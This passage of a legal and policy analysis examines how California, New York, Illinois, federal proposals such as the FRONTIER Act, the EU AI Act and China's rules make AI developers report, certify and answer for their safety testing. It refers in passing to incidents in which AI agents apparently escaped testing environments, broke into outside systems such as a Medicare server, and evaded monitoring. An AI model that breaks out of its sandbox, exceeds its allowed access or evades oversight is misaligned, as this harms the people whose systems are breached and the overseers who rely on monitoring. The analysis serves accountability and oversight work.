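In California, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million because the company failed to follow its own framework, and up to another $1 million because it falsely said it had. The good-faith exception could defeat only the claim over the false statement. If a software fault had marked the test complete and the person who wrote the report reasonably relied on that record, the statement might be excused, but the company would still have skipped the test. If the release manager knew the test had been skipped, the company would have no defence to either claim. The manager would not face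 a penalty under SB 53 in either case, because the penalties apply to the developer.

New York's law would work the same way, except that the limit rises to $3 million for each violation after the first. It isn't clear whether a skipped test and a false claim about it would count as a first and a subsequent violation. If they did, the company would risk up to $4 million. The act gives DIGIT no power to withdraw the company's registration as punishment.

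Both states would first have to discover the omission. The transparency report must summarise the risk assessments and their results, so an attentive reader might notice that the biology test is missing. A company that redacts part of the report to protect trade secrets or security must keep the full version for five years, and investigators could compare the two. Otherwise the state would depend on an employee to report the omission. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and James's office issued an alert in September 2026 urging AI workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

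In Illinois, an auditor could catch the omission without a whistleblower by asking for the result of every promised test. The auditor must be independent and experienced, and the developer must give it access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). But the company might hear about the omission only at the next annual audit, long after the release. Neither the framework duty nor the audit starts until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so an auditor would have nothing to check in 2027. SB 315 follows the other two laws closely enough that its penalties would likely apply to the broken promise too.

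California legislators have also considered two proposals that rely mainly on statements from outside assessors. An early version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers whose models were certified would have had a legal defence against some injury claims. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take complaints. According to DLA Piper, Virginia has only ordered a study of independent verification.

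A developer in any of these states can avoid trouble more simply by removing the test from its framework. New York gives it 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, so it could drop the test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish both weeks later, as long as it said nothing misleading in the meantime. An auditor who checked only compliance with the framework would find no violation.

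### The first accusation, and a lawsuit under older law

A dispute much like this example arose in February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk, but the group said the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

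OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model.

That explanation would help OpenAI under the good-faith exception, because a company that announces its interpretation is less likely to be deceiving anyone. A court would still have to decide what the framework meant and whether OpenAI had followed it, and OpenAI, which wrote the framework, would be arguing for the looser reading. If courts accept such readings easily, developers will have good reason to write their next frameworks vaguely. There is no public sign that California has sought a penalty over the allegation.

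When California sued OpenAI, it used older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on the company around the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and wider monitoring of AI companies' compliance with state law. Bonta filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Press accounts of the complaint do not mention a claim under SB 53.

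Part of the case concerns the kind of statement that SB 53 was written for. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its testing was strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri answered that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has been transparent about the attack.

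California's older Unfair Competition Law is probably easier to use against such assurances than SB 53. It covers statements likely to deceive the public, even if the business did not intend to deceive, and the state doesn't have to connect them to a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also has no exception like SB 53's for statements that were honest and reasonable.

Its penalties are lower per violation, at $2,500, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Bonta's office counts 80 known incidents, which at one violation each would come to only $200,000. But courts can count violations by the number of people a business misled, which could produce a far larger sum for a company with so many users. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices, install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments,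 according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 in August, after lobbying against the bill in 2025. Fortune (2026) cites an expert who thought the request might partly reflect a wish to prevent catastrophe, but that tougher rules could also protect the company's lead by hindering its competitors.

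## Federal reporting orders and the bills before Congress

The federal government made frontier developers report on their safety work before any state did. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training, or planning to train, the most powerful AI models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence and assess its capabilities. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Congress has not replaced it. The most detailed bill before the House, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside assessors, but nobody at the developer, to sign for the developer's safety work.

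### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the state laws later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed.

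A developer had to report its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from intruders, as well as who held the model's weights and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and explain how it had responded. These duties began with training, so they covered models that were never released.

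The Commerce Department sent out a first survey in early 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter. A company would have to notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting, a company would have to keep filing for a time, even if only to affirm that it had nothing new to report.

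The order did not require an oath, although the Defense Production Act allows the government to take sworn testimony. The bureau's surveys of other industries usually end with a page where a company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge, above a reminder that lying to the government is a crime. If the AI survey followed that template, named people at AI companies were already certifying safety facts in 2024. Anyone who willfully refused to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

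If the model behind the Medicare breach was large enough, a rule like this would have let the government know that OpenAI was training it and how it had done in tests. The government might still not have learned of the breach, because the order did not list incidents among the things to report, and the bureau would have had to think of asking about them.

Critics argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to keep factories supplied in wartime, and that a president was stretching it to supervise software. Supporters could answer that Commerce had used the same power to survey defence suppliers for decades. Because Biden had not gone through Congress, Trump could revoke the order on his own. He did so before any court had settled the dispute, and the bureau never finished its rule.

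### What the FTC can put under oath

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has a power closer to certification. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file annual or special reports or to answer specific questions in writing, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It can require them to respond under oath. Anyone who willfully makes a false statement in such a report can go to prison for up to three years.

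The commission has already sent 6(b) orders to AI companies. In January 2024 it asked Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. In 2025 it sent orders about chatbots and children. Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus*, relaying Bloomberg, mentions the 2025 inquiry as a forerunner of the one in 2026.

For its 2026 investigation, the FTC seems to have used civil investigative demands rather than 6(b) orders, which press accounts do not mention. These demands are a kind of subpoena that the agency uses to gather evidence before possible litigation. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make executives testify. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC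 probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, add that the investigation covers METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

A civil investigative demand also requires someone at the company who knows the facts to swear that it has produced every document the demand covers. Any written answers must be under oath as well. Federal law can therefore already compel an AI developer to make a sworn statement about its safety records, though only one company at a time and usually after something has gone wrong. The sworn certificate covers only whether the company has produced all the documents it has. If nobody at the company ever searched a training log for break-ins, there may be no document about a break-in to produce.

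The FTC could probably use 6(b) to ask for more without waiting for Congress. It could order each frontier developer to file a sworn annual report listing the tests its framework requires, when it ran each one, and every case in which an agent got into an outside system. Federal paperwork rules require White House clearance for questions sent to ten or more companies, but there are few enough frontier developers that the FTC could stay below that number. The companies might still challenge the order as too burdensome or outside the agency's authority. A later commission could also stop requiring the reports with a single vote.

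### A voluntary accord

The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls the accord self-regulatory and notes that news of the FTC investigation broke one day later. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. A court could not punish a company merely for breaking its promise to hire an auditor, although the FTC might argue that the company had deceived its customers if it had advertised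 that promise.

Ten days later, after what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced a stricter-sounding, industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the force. An announcement cannot by itself create a duty that a court will enforce. The government would need a statute, as Biden had, or a term in its contracts with the companies.

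### Who vouches for what in the FRONTIER Act

The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act would turn much of this into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

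The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. Any company above the 10^26 threshold is a frontier developer. It is "large" if over the past three years it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because the middle tier depends mostly on spending, it could include a well-funded start-up with little revenue. California and New York would exempt such a company from their heaviest duties.

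A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the filings. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, as under the state laws, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for it. This would make it harder for developers to avoid a test by leaving it out of their frameworks, but only if the minimum requirements included that test.

Every large developer would also have to hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework. The lead auditor would have to sign the report to certify the results. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid a fee that depends on its findings, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor.

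Very large developers would also need to be assessed by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. An auditor checks whether a company has followed its plan, while an IVO would also judge whether the plan is good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a great deal to opinion. The IVO would have to report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously at least every six months, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw the report.

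A senior official of the IVO must sign each report and certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the IVO was qualified, had no conflict of interest and followed the rules for assessments. This is the most demanding certification in the bill because the official is vouching for facts about another company, which may not have disclosed everything. The official has some protection because the developer must give the IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the report must describe any limits on that access.

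Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement about its identity and ownership. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the Under Secretary a summary of "an assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This wording seems to require that an assessment exist, unlike "any assessment" in the California and New York laws. After each IVO report, a very large developer must file a post-assessment report that summarises the findings.

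None of the bill's nine sections requires an officer of the developer to sign or certify any of these. The Under Secretary might be able to require a signature by regulation, because the bill lets her prescribe the "formats, and procedures" for submissions, and a signature line would probably count as format. A developer would have a better case against a rule that made its chief executive swear to the contents, because the bill does require certification, but only from outsiders.

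A reasonable argument for putting the burden on an outside assessor is that it has less to gain from a flattering report than the company does, and can catch honest mistakes that a chief executive would certify in good faith. But the assessments would take time to begin. They become mandatory a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client, and she has 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. If she took all of that time, no developer would need an IVO until at least 18 months after the bill became law, whereas a company officer could sign a certificate in the first week.

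### False statements the bill would miss

The bill's rules on false statements differ from one document to the next, and some of the most important documents have none.

| Document | Who certifies it | Falsehoods the bill expressly punishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Nobody | Knowing inaccuracy or false impression, unless honest and reasonable | $1 million per day |
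| Incident report | Nobody | None | None specific to falsehood |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Nobody | None | None specific to falsehood |
| Disclosure statement | Nobody | Any false information | $10,000 per day |
| Annual audit report | Lead auditor | None | None |
| IVO report | Senior IVO official | Knowing and material misrepresentation or omission | Loss of licence |
| Post-assessment report | Nobody | Any material misrepresentation or omission | $1 million per day |

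The clause on transparency reports, section 4(e), is weaker than the state laws in two ways. It applies only to those reports, while California and New York also cover what a company says elsewhere about its catastrophic risks. It also penalises a false statement only if the company knew it was false. If an executive approved, without checking, a transparency report that listed a biology test nobody ran, California could penalise the company. Under section 4(e), the company would be liable only if he, or someone else whose knowledge counts as the company's, knew the test had not been run. The section also exempts honest and reasonable statements, but this exception rarely matters, because a company that knowingly publishes something false can seldom claim to have been honest.

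Post-assessment reports are treated more strictly, because Section 5(p) punishes a material misrepresentation or omission in them and does not mention knowledge. A court would probably treat that silence as deliberate, since the clause on IVOs just before it says "knowingly". But these reports contain mostly the IVO's findings, a copy of the framework and contact details. The developer is therefore held to a stricter standard for repeating the IVO's findings than for describing its own tests.

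If an IVO discovers that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. The developer must then tell the Under Secretary what it is doing about the problem. The bill penalises a developer that doesn't respond, but its misrepresentation clause covers only ordinary post-assessment reports, so it also leaves out false answers in these emergencies.

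General law fills part of these gaps. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and responses to supplemental reports all go to a federal agency, so a deliberate lie in one can be a crime under section 1001. That law can also apply to individuals at the developer, while the bill's own fines would not. Section 1001 does not cover careless falsehoods. If a developer's quarterly summary said that no agent had evaded monitoring, but nobody had checked, the government might have no remedy unless it could show that the company had failed to make the assessment.

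The people who must sign face few penalties under the bill. The fines in section 4 apply to developers, so an auditor who certified a false result would not owe one. The fines in section 5 also apply to developers, though a dishonest IVO could lose its licence, and a court might order it to comply. The IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless a victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. Section 1001 would again cover deliberate lies, most clearly those of an IVO, because it reports directly to the government.

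The risk of losing its licence might still influence an IVO, though perhaps not as the sponsors intend. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. A cautious IVO would therefore list every weakness it could think of. A long list could help engineers, but officials might struggle to tell the serious weaknesses from the ones the IVO included to protect itself.

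### What a violation would cost

The federal penalties are much larger than the states', because each day a violation continues counts as a new one. If the developer in the earlier example released its model on 1 March without the biology test it had promised, and its auditor noticed on 1 December, the breach of the framework would have lasted 275 days. If a court agreed that a skipped test remains a violation until someone runs it, the Attorney General could ask for up to $275 million, compared with $1 million in California. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports could also sue.

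The bill provides for prison only for defying an emergency order. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for ten years. The Secretary would rely heavily on reports from developers and IVOs when deciding whether to issue an order. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

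The bill counts any "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. It doesn't define the phrase, but the Medicare breach, in which an agent broke into a government server while looking for statistics, could plausibly qualify. OpenAI's report would then have been due by about 15 August, because the bill has the same 72-hour limit as New York, but it would have gone to the federal Commerce Department. The bill doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, nor does it require the Under Secretary to inform Australia.

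### Whether states could ask for more

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The word "new" does not reliably settle which existing laws the section would override, but the sponsors' intent is clear from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by Rep. Trahan's office, which names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targets.

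This part of the bill matters most for certification. The transparency area includes what a developer discloses "to any State" about its safety practices and test results. A state law that made a chief executive swear that the company had run its tests would clearly fall within that area. The bill would therefore prevent states from requiring an officer's certificate, and it doesn't create a federal requirement for one. States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, so California's older law against unfair and deceptive business practices would probably survive.

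Earlier attempts to override state AI laws were broader. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal regulation overrides some state AI laws where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

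Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, in June and later split it into 11 bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft limited preemption to three years, but section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. Some of the debate has missed this change. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, criticised a three-year ban at a panel in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to a ban with no expiry date.

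The case for a single federal rule is stronger for frontier safety than for most AI law. A model trained in California can cause a disaster in Ohio, and Fiefia himself said that catastrophic risks crossing state lines were a matter for the federal government. Obernolte argues that developers need "clear rules of the road". Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same panel that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. That is a weak argument for this bill, which covers only companies that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws in general would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the CCIA, on its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI.

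EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. By that test, the FRONTIER Act does well on fines and outside verification, but it falls short on false statements and has no whistleblower protections.

### Prospects in the next Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

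On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version, which would replace the ban on state rules with a federal floor and let more protective state laws stand. Citing Politico, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and she may go ahead without him. Under the outline, federal officials could also order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Press accounts of the outline do not mention a certificate signed by a company officer, but a floor would let a state require one. A court might then have to decide whether requiring an oath makes a state law "more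 protective" or only adds paperwork.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, proposes to rely much less on what developers say. Her National AI Charter Act, which is still a framework, would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would also need approval from Congress. High-risk systems would undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Government testers could observe a model's behavior directly instead of relying on a company officer's statement. However, they would need staff, computers and expertise that no federal agency has on that scale, and they would still have to ask the company what its agents had been doing internally.

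Disclosure and outside audits have the best chance of passing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said at the same September event as Obernolte that large developers and safety advocates already support them. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, thinks a federal bill modelled on the New York and Illinois laws would meet less resistance from industry because OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape those laws. A bill on that model would not require an oath either. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, since Trump can veto whatever the new majorities pass.

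## Reports to regulators in the European Union and China

Like the American states, the European Union requires AI developers to report on their safety work but doesn't require them to swear to their reports. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can question developers and fine them for careless answers. The AI Act of 2024 established both the reporting duties and the Commission's powers. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. China requires companies to file a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public, and it can withdraw its approval if a filing is false.

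European duties are heaviest for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", models capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs in this category, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models than any American state law, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

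### Documentation, frameworks and incident reports

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from intruders and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

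Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires each signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework. The framework sets out tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier would require, and an estimate of when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier it has already reached. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

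At least once a year, the company must also review whether it has followed its framework and record "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". The developer in the earlier example would have to record that it skipped a promised biology test. The Code does not clearly require the company to send the review to the AI Office, but the Commission could ask for it.

Deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious injury or damage to property or the environment. These periods run from when the company learns that its model was involved. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company can therefore report early on partial information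 and correct it later. The Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

If the Code had applied to the Medicare breach and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 17 August, five days after its security team wrote up the incident.

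### What a Model Report contains

The Model Report is the closest European equivalent to the certificates in SB 1047. A signatory must give the AI Office one for each model with systemic risk by the time it puts the model on the market, or an interim version then and the full report within 15 business days. It must contain:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it, and how people use it or are expected to
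- the behaviour the company intends, which, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, includes how the model should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the risks it identified and the results of its tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
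- its safeguards and their known limitations
- any reports by independent outside evaluators
- developments that have changed the risks, such as serious incidents

The random samples help officials detect a misleading summary with little effort. If a company reports that its model refused every dangerous biology question, but a sample shows it answering one, an official can see the contradiction without access to the model. The AI Office can also ask for more samples. It cannot use samples to check the company's view that a risk is acceptable, because that view is a judgement.

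A company must update the report when it has reason to think its justification has been materially undermined. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

Under the Code, a board committee or independent body oversees the risks, and executives who run core parts of the business, such as research or products, manage the risks in their own areas. Another executive, who must not run a core business, supports and monitors that work, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks it. A regulator who finds an error should therefore know whom to ask about it. But the Code does not require any of these people to swear to the Model Report, and the Act's fines for providers apply to the company.

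### Fines for careless answers

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

Someone with legal authority to represent the company must answer. A lawyer may do it, but the company remains fully responsible for what the lawyer says. The company therefore has to find out what its staff know before it answers.

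According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, Article 101 of the Act allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, including inaccurate, incomplete or misleading replies. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

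This standard is much stricter than perjury because it covers negligence. The officer in the earlier example, who trusted a dashboard that wrongly marked a crashed test complete, did not lie. But the Commission could fine a company for the same mistake if a careful company would have noticed the crash. It could also fine a company for an answer that is literally true but misleading, and it can ask follow-up questions.

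It is less clear whether a company risks this particular fine for a misleading Model Report that it filed without being asked. The Commission can avoid this uncertainty by requesting the same information under Article 91.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48 instead says the 30-odd replies were about safety, and reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

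The documents were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. The word "simple" is confusing because, for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. Article 91, which covers the models themselves, does not distinguish simple requests from others and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", so these requests were probably binding despite their title.

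The EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts disagree on whether the Act applies. One difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, while agents under test may run on models that only the company can use. The Code extends risk management to development before release, which helps the Commission more if the company later sells the model in Europe than if it never releases it.

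### How the Commission can check

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel, and can appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. It also lets the Commission make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

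The Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Testing a model can show what it does now, but not whether the company ran a particular test in the past. To establish that, officials would need the company's records or someone who was there. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for such people, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that engineers and contractors can use it to answer follow-up questions without giving their names.

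The implementing regulation also requires a qualified electronic signature on documents sent digitally to the Commission. Under EU law, such a signature has the same effect as a handwritten one and identifies a particular person. A company that contests the Commission's preliminary findings must also prove that whoever submits its reply has authority to act for it. The signature does not amount to a sworn statement that the contents are true. The regulation covers evaluations and fining proceedings, so the signature requirement may not apply to every request made before them. But the Commission can reopen a case if it relied on misleading information when closing it.

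### Must a company admit an infringement?

In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a company under investigation by the European Commission has no general right to silence. It must answer factual questions and hand over documents even if they help prove an infringement, but the Commission can't force it to admit the infringement. The Commission was investigating a suspected plastics cartel and had ordered Orkem, a French chemicals producer, to answer its questions. Orkem had to say when producers had met and who had attended, but it did not have to explain the purpose of steps they had taken on prices or describe any system for sharing out sales quotas.

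The Court confirmed in *Commission v SGL Carbon* (2006) that the protection does not extend to existing documents. These cases concern competition law, but they rest on general rights of defence, so courts would probably follow them under the AI Act. If so, the Commission could ask OpenAI when an agent entered an outside system, which model it ran on and when staff found out, and could demand the logs. It could not make the company answer "Did you fail to mitigate systemic risk, as Article 55 requires?" It is less clear whether the Commission could ask which promised tests the company skipped. That is a question of fact, but a signatory's answer might come close to admitting a breach.

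A company may refuse to answer a question that would force it to incriminate itself, but it may not lie. In *Dalmine v Commission* (2007), the Court rejected a complaint about self-incrimination because the company had been free not to answer the request. If a court treated the AI Office's "simple" August requests as voluntary, the companies that answered them would have a weaker claim to this protection.

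Individuals have more protection than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), a case about insider dealing, the Court held that a person may refuse to answer an authority if the answers could lead to criminal punishment or a penalty of a criminal nature. A European law that required a chief technology officer to swear, under threat of prison, that the company had complied would therefore face a stronger objection than one that required the company to answer questions. American law, by contrast, gives companies no privilege against self-incrimination.

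### China's security filings

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment from providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this to include most public chatbots. A provider may assess itself or hire an outside firm. It submits the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. That office reviews the report and can test the service before the national office decides. The procedure is called a filing but works much like a licence. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

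The company must separately file its algorithm with the CAC online, together with another self-assessment and a letter of commitment.

The security assessment contains facts that an official can readily check by putting test questions to the model. Under technical requirements that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should refuse. But most of the 31 risks on the committee's list concern content, such as challenges to the political system, discrimination or false information, so a model that is very good at breaking into servers could still pass.

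The committee's October 2023 draft came closer than the European rules to certification by named officers. It required three people to sign a self-assessment: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment (a senior manager or the head of cybersecurity) and the person in charge of its legal part (a senior manager or the head of legal affairs).

The fine for a false algorithm filing is small. Under rules in force since March 2022, the CAC can issue a warning and revoke a filing that a company obtained by concealing facts or submitting false material. In serious cases it can also suspend updates to the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about $14,000. The Interim Measures also allow officials to suspend a generative AI service for serious violations. For a company with millions of users, a suspension would cost far more than the fine, so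 it has good reason to keep its filings accurate even without an oath.

The filing duty applies only to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, and the Interim Measures exempt those that develop or use generative AI without doing so. Under these rules, a Chinese developer running an internal agent like the one that broke into Medicare would not have had to file anything about the agent.

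## The non-communist affidavits of American union officers, 1947 to 1959

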